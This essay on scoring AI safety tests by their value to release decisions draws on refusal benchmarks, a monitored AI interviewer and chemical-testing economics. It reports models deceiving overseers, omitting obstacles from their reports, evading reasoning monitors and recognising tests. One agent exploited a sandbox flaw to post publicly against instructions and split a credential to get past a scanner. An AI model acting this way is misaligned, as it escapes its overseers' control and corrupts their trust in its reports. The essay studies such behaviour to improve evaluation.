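On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests given to GPT-4o mini, the method had no significant advantage at a threshold of 95 percent. The model refused most of the requests almost every time, but with a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95 percent sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95 percent (see the table of clean runs). Nearly every prompt therefore needs a long series of runs, which probably explains the lack of advantage. With a threshold of 80 percent, 13 refusals are enough, and the method can move on to the few doubtful prompts. At thresholds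 of 80 percent or lower, it saved between 54 and 84 percent of the runs. Those savings alone don't justify lowering the threshold, since a model that complies with one harmful request in five may be unfit for release.

The count also doesn't measure how bad the worst prompt is. Kher and colleagues estimate a 90 percent probability that, for at least one of the 100 requests, GPT-4o mini refuses less than 2 percent of the time. An attacker who found that request would succeed on almost every attempt. Kher and colleagues' framework can estimate the worst prompt's refusal rate, but the selection rule targets the count, which has a convenient formula. A developer worried mainly about determined attackers would need a rule that searches for the worst prompt.

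### Estimating averages and finding failures

For some tests, the main expense is grading the answers, especially if the graders are doctors or other experts. Active testing selects which answers to grade. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, which can be much smaller than the tested model, to predict where the tested model will do badly. Evaluators grade more of those answers and weight each result to correct for the uneven selection. The goal is an accurate estimate of average loss, so this too is a precision rule. The method typically reduced the estimate's error by 25 to 50 percent compared with random selection.

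Choosing the questions about which a model seems most uncertain can make an evaluation less accurate. In *Generative Active Testing* (2026), Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues report that the best method reduced estimation error by about 40 percent on three sets of medical and science questions. But choosing by the raw entropy of the model's answers nearly doubled the error overall compared with random selection. The researchers attribute this increase to language models' unreliable confidence, since models can be sure of wrong answers. Raw entropy also differs from expected information gain (EIG) because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator already knew the quantity being estimated.

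*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses one rule to estimate a model's average performance and another to find its failures. Both rules use a statistical model, learned from earlier systems' results, of which questions AI systems tend to fail together.

To estimate the average, ProEval picks the question that most reduces the variance of the estimate. It came within 1 percentage point of the true average with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods, and sometimes needed only one or two. So few are enough because most of the estimate comes from the earlier systems' results. The choice of questions doesn't depend on the new model's answers, so evaluators can list the questions beforehand.

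This is efficient if the new model resembles its predecessors. In one set of experiments, learning from dissimilar models increased the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore normally compares models' past results and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three similar models. That check can detect a model with unusual scores, but a model with a covert harmful goal might score like its predecessors on every question in the benchmark.

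ProEval searches for failures by selecting the questions with the most uncertain scores from those the model will probably fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 30 percent of the math questions chosen this way and 7 percent of those chosen at random. This selection helps find weaknesses, but the 30 percent figure would greatly overstate the model's general error rate.

Huang and colleagues also had another language model write new questions based on the likely failures. In math, these guided questions produced failures roughly three to four times as often as unguided ones. On a test of everyday reasoning, 30 percent of unguided questions produced failures, compared with 26 to 40 percent of guided ones, although the guided questions were more varied. Searching for failures is closer to testing for decision value than estimating an average score is, because it prioritizes results that weigh against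 release. But the search treats all failures above its cutoff as equally worth finding, and these trials covered reasoning mistakes, not dangerous behavior.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show how much dangerous behavior an average can conceal. They ran each of the 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times on two small open models. They then ran every prompt another 150 times to see what the first five runs had missed.

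| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in the 5 runs but not in the 150 | 790 | 214 |

The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, but the number of prompts known to cause one doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A prompt that draws an unsafe response 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of drawing none in five runs and a 78 percent chance of drawing at least one in 150.

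Few evaluators can run every prompt 150 times. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore trained a predictor on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five runs, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10 percent contained 25.4 percent of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7 percent of Gemma's, compared with the 10 percent expected from random selection. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did nearly as well, finding 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma.

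About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were on prompts ranked outside the top 10 percent, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low-ranked prompt isn't necessarily safe. The labels also contain errors; the automated judge agreed with a human grader on 80 percent of sampled responses.

Whether an evaluator should estimate the average or search for failures depends on the decision. Five runs per prompt gave a good enough average here for judging harm from ordinary use, provided the prompts resemble that use. An evaluator concerned about attackers who share any prompt that works needs to find as many of the hidden failures as possible.

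### Tools that aim at a decision

Some tools stop testing when the verdict is clear rather than when the estimate is precise. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, describes several that accept a model, reject it, or defer to a more expensive judge. Designing a tool to reach a verdict can change which prompts it chooses, even if nobody has specified how bad each mistake would be.

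*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a method for developers to judge whether an update has improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it about the same. An automated judge predicts the result for every prompt, and people check a selection of these predictions. The method limits the probability of a wrong verdict no matter when the checking stops. It works like a series of bets against each possible verdict, and rules a verdict out once the bets against it have won enough. The size of each bet is limited so that a single surprising result can't lose more than all the winnings so far.

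Suppose the judge gives a 99 percent probability that only the new version answered a certain prompt correctly. A rule that minimizes the variance of the estimate would rarely check that prompt. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method must give more weight to results it rarely checks. A surprise on that prompt would therefore cause a large loss, so every bet has to stay small and evidence builds up slowly. Zhou and colleagues instead check each prompt at least in proportion to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction. Their method needed fewer labels than any alternative they tried. The variance rule needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent.

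This resembles the contrast between the quirk probe and the tempting opportunity, since the most useful check may be one that will probably confirm what everyone expects. But Zhou and colleagues don't assign a loss to each kind of mistake. Under their limit, declaring a worsened model improved counts as no more serious than declaring an improved model unchanged.

The closest of these tools to VOI helps companies decide which language model to use for which kind of work. In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a company with a fixed budget that needs models for tasks such as coding and customer support. Their method finds the best assignment of models to tasks under current estimates of quality, then solves the problem again using the estimates least favorable to that assignment, within the remaining uncertainty. If the assignment is still the best, more testing can't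 improve the choice. If another assignment is better, the differences between the two show which combinations of model and task are unsettled, and the company can focus further testing on the closest choices.

Like VOI, this method assigns no value to evidence that couldn't change the action, and it has a stated objective, the average quality of the work. However, it selects combinations of model and task to evaluate, not individual prompts, and its objective doesn't account for the option of withholding a model or the harm that releasing one might do.

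With the level of scoring error that Khosravi and Huo measured in real data, the method could declare the choice settled in only 1 of 210 cases. They allow for scores that consistently misrepresent quality, for example because an automated grader gives longer answers higher scores. More runs don't remove this kind of error. It also affects the clean-run calculation, because if a grader always marks a certain harmful response as safe, the failure rate could be well above 1 in 1,000 even after 3,000 clean runs.

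### From rates of behavior to goals

None of these tools scores prompts by a stated utility for releasing or withholding a model. Nearly all of them estimate rates of behavior, but the release examples depend on the probability that a model has a harmful goal. To infer this probability from a rate, an evaluator needs to know how often models with each goal would show the behavior.

In the worked release decision, a harmful model takes the tempting opportunity 40 percent of the time and a harmless one 1 percent of the time. If runs are independent given the model's goal, five clean runs reduce the probability that the model is harmful from 5 percent to 0.4 percent. The rate itself remains uncertain after those five runs, because with a uniform prior its 95 percent upper bound is still 39 percent. Estimating the rate precisely would take far more testing than judging whether the model's goal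 is harmful.

Repeating a test helps less when harmful behavior is rare. Suppose a harmful model misbehaves only once in 1,000 runs and a harmless model never does. After 58 clean runs, the probability that the model is harmful is still 4.7 percent, and reducing it to 0.3 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs. Repetition also can't help if the harmful model recognizes the test every time and behaves well, although more realistic tests, such as deployment simulations, may make recognition less likely.

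*Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) comes closer to testing goals because it compares hypotheses directly. An evaluator knows that one of several candidate language models is behind an interface and chooses prompts one at a time to identify it. The method, TIPTOE, also accounts for the resources an evaluator spends once to build each test, even if the test is rarely useful. If the candidates were trained to have different goals, the same approach could test hypotheses about goals. The evaluator would first have to train or find those models, and a new model's goal might not match any of theirs.

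A developer could add a release utility to the existing tools without new statistical methods, and score each possible run by how much its result is expected to reduce the loss from the release decision rather than the variance. But a strict limit needs 3,000 clean runs, and one of them would almost never change the decision, so the developer would have to value runs in batches, as with the noisy audit.

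## Field measurements of what testing was worth

To score runs by their effect on a decision, a developer has to estimate what a better decision is worth. Researchers have made such estimates for an AI job interviewer, companies choosing among language models, and chemical safety tests. All the estimates combine measured data with assumed losses, so they are more informative about what affects the value of information (VOI) than about how large it is.

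### An AI job interviewer

Zara is a voice-and-video AI agent that interviews job candidates for micro1, a recruiting company. *Reliability of AI Agents*, by Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito, analyzes micro1's evaluations of Zara from March to August 2026. About every two weeks, reviewers watched a sample of recorded interviews and scored them for nine kinds of problem, such as slow replies or audio out of sync with the video. They scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches. In those five months, micro1 updated Zara's production version three times.

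Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation is worth nothing if its findings can't affect repairs. If the engineers have no time for repairs, or make them on a schedule fixed in advance, the agent fails just as often with evaluation as without it, and the company loses what it spent on reviewers. This is the usual condition for zero value of information, applied to a system already in use.

Too much repair capacity can also make a finding worthless. In one of their examples, exactly one of two suspected faults is real, each is equally likely, and the real one causes a loss of 10. An evaluation would show which fault is real. The table gives the value of that finding when each repair costs 1 and when repairs are free.

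| Repairs the company can make | Expected gain without the finding | Expected gain with it | VOI if a repair costs 1 | VOI if repairs are free | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two columns of expected gains assume that a repair costs 1. A company that can make only one repair would otherwise have to guess which fault is real, so the finding is worth 5. A company that can make two will fix both anyway, so the finding saves it only the cost of the unnecessary repair. If repairs were free, the finding would save it nothing. If a repair cost more than 10, the finding would also be worth nothing, because the company would leave the fault alone. Expected information gain (EIG) is 1 bit in every case.

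A developer with time for only one round of retraining before a launch is in the middle row, where it matters most to know which fault is worse. The interviewing company may have been closer to the top row. It received findings every two weeks but changed the production agent only three times. After the first update, in April, the rate of critical failures, such as dropped sessions, rose to a peak of 6.3 percent in May before falling to 2.5 percent in August. Zhang and Esposito interpret this as a problem that had been found but not yet fixed, although a fault in the recording system may have caused some of the apparent failures. They also caution that the record would look the same whether the company was short of engineers or chose to bundle many changes into a few updates.

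### How long a result stays useful

An evaluation describes the agent on the day of the interviews, and the agent can change afterward. Zhang and Esposito model the company's uncertainty, measured as a variance, as growing steadily after each batch. If it starts at *P* and grows by *q* each week, it becomes as large as a change of size *D* after

$$s=\frac{D^2-P}{q}\ \text{weeks}$$

They set *D* to 0.20 standard deviations, the improvement in the overall score around the April update and the largest they saw around any update. By their estimate of *q*, the company would reach that point after about five weeks. It could then no longer tell from its last evaluation whether a change that large had happened since.

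The 95 percent interval for this estimate runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement came in one jump in late May, when the company had logged no update. Without that jump, the scores are consistent with an agent that didn't change between updates. The five weeks are therefore a rough warning about this agent, and other agents could stay stable for much longer. Zhang and Esposito suggest three causes for the jump: a change the engineers didn't log, a change the vendor made to the underlying model without renaming it, or a different mix of candidates.

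The same model gives a rule for how often to test. When sampling error is small, the best interval between batches is

$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

where *c* is the cost of a batch and *κ* measures how much the company loses by acting on an uncertain estimate. If batches cost four times as much, the company should test half as often. If mistakes cost four times as much, it should test twice as often. Zhang and Esposito knew neither *c* nor *κ*, so they could not say whether a fortnight was the right interval.

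Expected information gain doesn't depend on the cost of a batch or of a mistake. It can account for aging results if the evaluator defines the hypotheses as states of the agent on the day of the decision instead of the day of the test. A model with fixed weights won't drift by itself, but its test results also age if the developer trains it further or gives it new tools after testing.

### What the interviewer's evaluations were worth

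Zhang and Esposito do not identify the causal effect of evaluation on the agent. The overall score, adjusted for differences between reviewers, rose by 0.53 standard deviations, but the company evaluated the whole deployment throughout, so there is no unevaluated agent to compare it with. The timing of code changes is also inconclusive. About 63 percent of the logged changes came within a week after reviewers finished half of a batch, compared with 67 percent expected by chance. Even in a simulation where every change followed a finding, the timing usually looked no different from chance.

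They therefore calculate how much credit the program would need to cover its cost. The reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month. In September, the company received 428 fewer complaints about interviews than it would have if interview complaints had stayed at their May ratio to complaints about other technical problems.

| Assumed cost of one complaint | Share of the reduction that evaluation must have caused |
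|---|---|
| $25 | 73% |
| $50 | 36% |
| $100 | 18% |

Nobody measured the cost of a complaint. The calculation also leaves out the engineers' time, which makes the program look cheaper than it was. It omits the harm to candidates who had a bad interview and didn't complain, which makes the program look less useful than it was. Using September favors the program, because the average reduction from June to September was much smaller.

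The scores could also have misled the company. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the existing reviewer. The raw average was flat over the whole period, but the score adjusted for this difference rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. A manager who trusted the raw average might have abandoned repairs that were working. The company could make the adjustment only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches.

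The closest case to a release decision in the record involved a test version of the agent. Reviewers' average overall rating of it fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, while engineers were rewriting how it reconnected dropped calls. The problem never reached production, which may have been the program's most valuable result, but the record doesn't show whether the ratings or the engineers' own tests led them to withdraw part of the work. The detailed checklist scores barely moved during the decline, so a company that relied on the checklist alone would have missed it. Zhang and Esposito recommend recording which finding prompted each change and deliberately varying the amount of evaluation over time. A developer that did both could later estimate what its tests were worth.

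### A $2.39 audit and a $35,000 gap

Khosravi and Huo, whose method for assigning language models to kinds of work appeared in the previous section, report that the audit in one setting cost about $2.39. In one calculation, they found that better information was worth about $35,000. The ratio of these figures doesn't measure the return on testing, because they come from different datasets and describe different information.

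The $2.39 paid for a randomized audit on LLMRouterBench, a collection of many models' recorded answers. A model can look good in a company's own logs because it received the easier requests. The audit corrects for this by scoring models on randomly chosen requests. It covered 35 percent of the combinations of model and kind of work.

The $35,000 comes from 150 paid software tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Lancer. Each total below includes the cost of the models' attempts and the payments for tasks that a model failed.

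| Information used to choose a model | Total cost of the 150 tasks |
|---|---|
| The best single model for everything | $71,625 |
| Each model's success rate in each of four price bands | $70,625 |
| Whether each model would succeed at each task | $35,625 |

The last row requires knowing every outcome in advance, so the $35,000 is the value of perfect information to someone who already has the success rates. Khosravi and Huo present it as an upper bound. Knowing the success rates saved only $1,000, and an audit that estimates average quality couldn't recover most of the $35,000, however large the sample.

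Comparing results within LLMRouterBench is fairer. With a generous running budget, correcting the logs raised the average quality score from 0.480 to 0.492, about a quarter of the gain possible with exact knowledge of average quality, which would have raised it to 0.526. The correction also raised running costs from $3,109 to $3,850 per million requests, because the better estimates led the company to choose more expensive models. If the score is the share of requests that a model handles correctly, the company gets 12,600 more correct answers per million requests for an extra $741, or about 6 cents each. At any realistic volume, the $2.39 hardly matters, and the audit was worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than about 6 cents.

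Another of their experiments suggests that correcting a test can lead to a worse decision when the test measures the wrong thing. It uses a log of video recommendations, with groups of videos in place of language models. Clicks are the recorded score, and likes are what the company is assumed to value. Choosing from the uncorrected log lost 1.76 likes per thousand requests compared with the best choice. Perfectly removing the log's selection bias, while still scoring by clicks, raised the loss to 2.01. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. If the increase is real, the selection bias had partly offset the error from scoring by clicks. This wouldn't contradict the theorem that free information never hurts, because the theorem assumes a decision-maker who knows how clicks relate to likes, and this one treated them as the same thing.

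### Slow and fast chemical tests

Chemical regulators face a choice much like a developer's, because they have far more chemicals than they can test thoroughly. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) add the time a test takes to the usual VOI calculation:

$$\text{net benefit}=\text{value of immediate results}-\text{cost of delay}-\text{cost of testing}$$

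The cost of delay is the value lost by waiting for test results before deciding. The comparison is between two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. The fast test takes one year, costs $5,000 and narrows the uncertainty about the chemical's toxicity to four orders of magnitude. The slow one takes five years, costs $5 million and narrows it to two.

They also consider two kinds of regulator. One weighs health benefits against the cost of reducing exposure. The other ignores that cost and acts only if it is at least 95 percent sure that the risk exceeds a set limit. The table gives the results for a fatal health effect, with dollar amounts in millions. The EIG column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old range of uncertainty to the new one.

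| Regulator | Initial uncertainty (orders of magnitude) | Test | EIG (bits) | Value of immediate results | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs costs | 7 | Fast | 0.8 | 9,817 | 2,859 | 6,958 |
| Weighs costs | 7 | Slow | 1.8 | 11,272 | 13,536 | −2,268 |
| Weighs costs | 5 | Fast | 0.3 | 744 | 98 | 646 |
| Weighs costs | 5 | Slow | 1.3 | 1,384 | 683 | 696 |
| Needs 95% certainty | 7 | Fast | 0.8 | 31,414 | 2,559 | 28,855 |
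| Needs 95% certainty | 7 | Slow | 1.8 | 36,704 | 13,594 | 23,105 |
| Needs 95% certainty | 5 | Fast | 0.3 | 183 | 15 | 168 |
| Needs 95% certainty | 5 | Slow | 1.3 | 2,257 | 836 | 1,416 |

The slow test always gives exactly one more bit of information than the fast test, because it leaves half the range of uncertainty. If results were immediate, it would also be more valuable in every case. With delay included, the fast test is better in the two cases with wider initial uncertainty, and the slow test is better in the other two. The slow test's advantage is largest in the last case, where the fast test, like a single run of the noisy audit, is usually too weak to cross the threshold. The fast test would make the stricter regulator sure enough to act on only 0.1 percent of chemicals, compared with 9.6 percent for the slow test.

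In the second row, the slow test is worse than no test. Even perfect information would be worth −$2,046 million if it took five years to arrive. Without a test, the regulator would immediately order a 73 percent cut in exposure. The calculation assumes that a regulator who orders the test leaves exposure unchanged until the results arrive, and so loses five years of that protection. A regulator who could order the cut now and revise it later would avoid most of this loss. A developer may have a similar option if it can release a model to a small group of customers while testing continues.

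The second row also depends heavily on an assumed loss, the cost of eliminating exposure, which Hagiwara and colleagues set at $2.2 billion a year. Doubling that cost makes an unnecessary restriction a more expensive mistake and changes the slow test's net benefit from −$2.3 billion to +$2.3 billion. Halving it lowers the net benefit to −$6.3 billion, but the EIG is 1.8 bits in all three cases.

A limited testing budget can reverse the ranking again. In the last case, the slow test is worth about eight times as much as the fast one for a single chemical. But one slow test costs as much as 1,000 fast ones, which would be worth $168 billion in total if all the chemicals were alike. Value per dollar is therefore the better score when many chemicals compete for the same money, and net benefit is better when there is only one decision. For a developer with one model and a fixed number of evaluator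 hours, the corresponding score is the value of the whole batch of tests that fits into those hours.

### The EPA's case study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied this framework to a real choice between two ways of assessing chemicals. In the new method, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product, scientists give rats a chemical for five days and measure gene activity in 12 tissues. They find the dose below which there are no coordinated changes in gene activity, and use it to set a safe daily dose for people. The traditional assessment relies on a two-year rodent study. Harrill (2024), in *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)*, estimates that the new method takes under a year and costs about $200,000, while the traditional one takes eight years and costs about $4 million. For 20 chemicals that already had official safe doses, the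 new method's values typically differed from the official ones by a factor of 2.3.

EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), a draft for outside review, compares the two methods in 306 scenarios that vary in human exposure, health effect, control cost, population size and type of regulator. For a regulator who weighs costs, the results favored the faster method in 81 percent of scenarios and neither method in 19 percent. For a regulator with a fixed risk limit, 9 percent of scenarios needed no test, and the faster method was better in 89 to 99 percent of the rest, depending on the measure of value. The median difference in net benefit over 20 years was about $47 billion for the regulator who weighs costs and $81 billion for the one with a fixed risk limit. The final version, *EPA Value of Information Report* by Devito, Harrill and colleagues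 (2024), also concludes that the faster method has significant health and economic benefits.

Delay accounts for nearly all of that difference, since the tests' prices differ by less than $4 million. In Harrill's simple example, a chemical imposes health costs of $10,000 a year on each of 100,000 people, so ending the exposure after two years instead of five saves $3 billion.

Net benefit can also show that neither test is worth running. For the regulator who weighs costs, the EPA often found a negative net benefit for the slow method, and less often for the fast one. When even the better test has a negative net benefit, the regulator should decide immediately, without testing. EIG can't identify these cases because it is never negative.

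The percentages are shares of scenarios that the EPA chose, not probabilities that the fast method is better for the next chemical. The dollar figures are for hypothetical chemicals and rely on assumed health costs, and the EPA had developed the method it was valuing. The ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the dollar figures because it held across a wide range of assumptions.

### Delay before a model release

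People remain exposed to a chemical while scientists test it, but withholding an AI model protects the public from it during testing. The main drawback of waiting is losing the benefit of a harmless model. In the release example, suppose the model will be useful for one year, and each week of testing removes 1/52 of the benefit of releasing it but leaves the loss from a harmful release unchanged. The tempting opportunity, with its VOI of 1.9, is then worth running only if it takes less than about ten weeks.

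A weaker test can also be the better choice. If the tempting opportunity takes six weeks, its value after accounting for the delay is 0.8. A simpler version might take one week and catch 30 percent of harmful models instead of 40 percent, with the same false-alarm rate. It would be worth 1.2. Ranking by EIG would put the six-week version first, as would ranking by VOI if the developer ignored the delay.

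## What AI developers' release decisions show

The EPA published the losses it assumed, so readers can recalculate which chemical test was worth running. An AI developer's public record of a release is usually just an announcement, some test results and a few remarks by staff. Readers can learn from it that a company changed its plans after a test and what reason it gave, but they can't calculate the test's VOI, which depends on what the company believed beforehand and what it would have done after other results.

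### One model withheld and one released

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered staying within the authorized scope of a task and reporting the actions it took.

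These tests changed a release decision, since the model had a launch date and OpenAI cited the results as its reason for cancelling. But "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't show how much deception OpenAI would have accepted, or whether the bar is a fixed rate or a comparison with the previous model. If a company compared each model only with the previous one and accepted a 10 percent increase in the deception rate each time, the rate would reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases.

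The results also don't show why the model misbehaved. It might leave actions out of its reports because it has a covert goal, or because its training rewarded reports that sounded complete. It would score poorly in either case, so a test can stop a release while revealing little about the model's goal. Because the model never reached the public, nobody can check how much harm the decision prevented.

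OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In its announcement, the company reported that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. It therefore responded to the problem with a repair instead of cancelling the release, as the company in the worked example could do once it was able to train the quirk away.

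The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI still released the model, but these findings may have affected the decision, because a release committee that learns a model can recognize tests should put less weight on every test the model passed.

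Public cases are also unrepresentative of testing as a whole. A company that finds a problem early can retrain the model before announcing a launch date, so there is no cancelled release to report. Some earlier decisions do become public. Mowshowitz recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Altman attributed the slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models.

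### Fixed tests for known failures

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model available. *GPT-6 Astra* discussed the model's system card and asked how the company defined and measured "aligned". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) named three kinds of measurement: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. The EIG and VOI assessments of each kind below are ours, not OpenAI's.

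A fixed test gives every new model the same scenarios and uses the same scoring, so evaluators can compare models. OpenAI researchers explain its weaknesses in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The scenarios may not cover the failures that matter or resemble ordinary use, and the model may realize it is being tested. Scores may then correlate poorly with behavior after release, and a new kind of misbehavior can go unnoticed until the public has the model.

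Test coverage was already a problem in 2025, when ChatGPT flattered users and encouraged some of their delusions. A former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company hadn't run the right tests, so it didn't know the model was violating the company's goals for it.

A fixed test that models nearly always pass has a low EIG. In the release example, suppose harmless models always pass a test and harmful models fail it 40 percent of the time. With a 5 percent prior probability that a model is harmful, only one model in 50 will fail. The test's EIG is 0.09 bits, but its VOI is 2.0, or 40 percent of the value of perfect information, because a failure would prove the model harmful. A developer could see dozens of models pass in a row and still have good reason to keep the test.

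That argument depends on harmful models continuing to fail the test. If a developer trains each model until it passes, a harmful model may learn to pass without losing the harmful goal, and the test would then be worthless. Training against a test doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents also made the model behave more safely in use.

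### Monitoring and simulated deployment

Those incidents came from monitoring, in which people or software review what a model does while it trains or works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's rules called for posting on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, then posted on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked an access credential the model was trying to use, so the model split the credential into pieces and reassembled it while its program ran.

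OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these behaviors. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, so it restored limited access. Monitoring therefore contributed to both pausing access and restoring it. The evidence for restoring access was weaker because a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier actions.

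Unlike a simulated test, monitoring collects evidence from actions that have real consequences. Suppose the developer in the release example first runs a trial with its own staff, and that monitoring would flag 60 percent of harmful models and 1 percent of harmless ones. The trial's VOI is 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the tempting opportunity. But if a harmful model would do damage worth 20 during the trial, the expected damage is 1.0, which cancels the advantage. If the damage would exceed about 58, the trial isn't worth running, although its EIG is the same.

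The case for staged release therefore depends heavily on how much damage a model could do inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise there, for example if a misaligned model tries to corrupt its successor. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehavior, also notes that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before public release. However informative that test is, it has no value for the decision to let staff use the model, because that decision was made earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation even earlier, before a company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

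Deployment simulation offers evidence about ordinary use without exposing new users to the model. OpenAI takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying information, keeps the beginning of each one and has the candidate model continue it. It uses the share of continuations that contain misbehavior to forecast the rate after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes.

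The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers excluded conversations with file attachments. They caution that their estimates best represent this filtered share of traffic. Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and systems that the simulation must imitate.

Simulation can also miss rare failures. If a behavior occurs once in a million conversations, a simulation of 100,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. A product that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases in that time.

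We think simulation provides a lot of information about common behaviors and less about goals, since models with different goals may behave alike in most conversations. Its VOI depends on how precise a forecast the decision requires. Suppose a company will accept a behavior in up to 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and the current rate is 2. A forecast that the rate will rise would be correct whether the new rate is 3 or 30, but the company should release the model only if it is 3. A method could predict the direction of most changes correctly and still lead to bad releases.

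OpenAI has already used simulation to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform repairs and deployment decisions, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, an online post about the paper. This is evidence that the simulations had decision value, but estimating how much would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without them.

### Adversarial audits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is planning an adversarial audit of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this kind of audit, investigators try to find or provoke misbehavior and choose each step based on what they have found so far. According to OpenAI's description of the plan, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities, search records of what the model did, and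 run experiments on versions saved during training.

EIG and VOI are both hard to calculate for such an audit in advance, because each formula requires a list of hypotheses and an investigator may find a failure that isn't on the list. Evaluators can add a hypothesis such as "some other harmful goal", but they would have to guess how often an audit would detect it. Either score could therefore badly undervalue open-ended work.

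Even a highly informative audit may leave the release decision unchanged. Investigators might learn which prompts make a model exaggerate its progress, but the company may already know about this behavior and have decided to accept it. Finding that a failure is possible also doesn't show how often it will occur. A developer could use deployment simulation to estimate that rate, and the two methods together might change a decision that neither would change alone.

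An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how often the investigators find faults that are there. In the AuditBench experiments, an automated investigator's success rate ranged from 22 to 58 percent depending on its tools. A developer could estimate the detection rate, which both scores require, by planting known faults in some models and asking auditors to find them.

### When the model recognizes the test

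Evaluation awareness weakens a test under both criteria by making different goal hypotheses predict similar results. Suppose a harmful model recognizes the tempting opportunity as a test with probability *r*, and then behaves exactly as a harmless model would. Its flag rate becomes

$$0.40(1-r)+0.01r$$

The table uses the original 5 percent prior and release utilities.

| Chance that a harmful model recognizes the test | Flag rate for harmful models | EIG (bits) | VOI |
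|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.067 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 20.5% | 0.027 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 8.8% | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 3.0% | 0.0008 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

VOI reaches zero at about 98 percent, slightly before EIG does.

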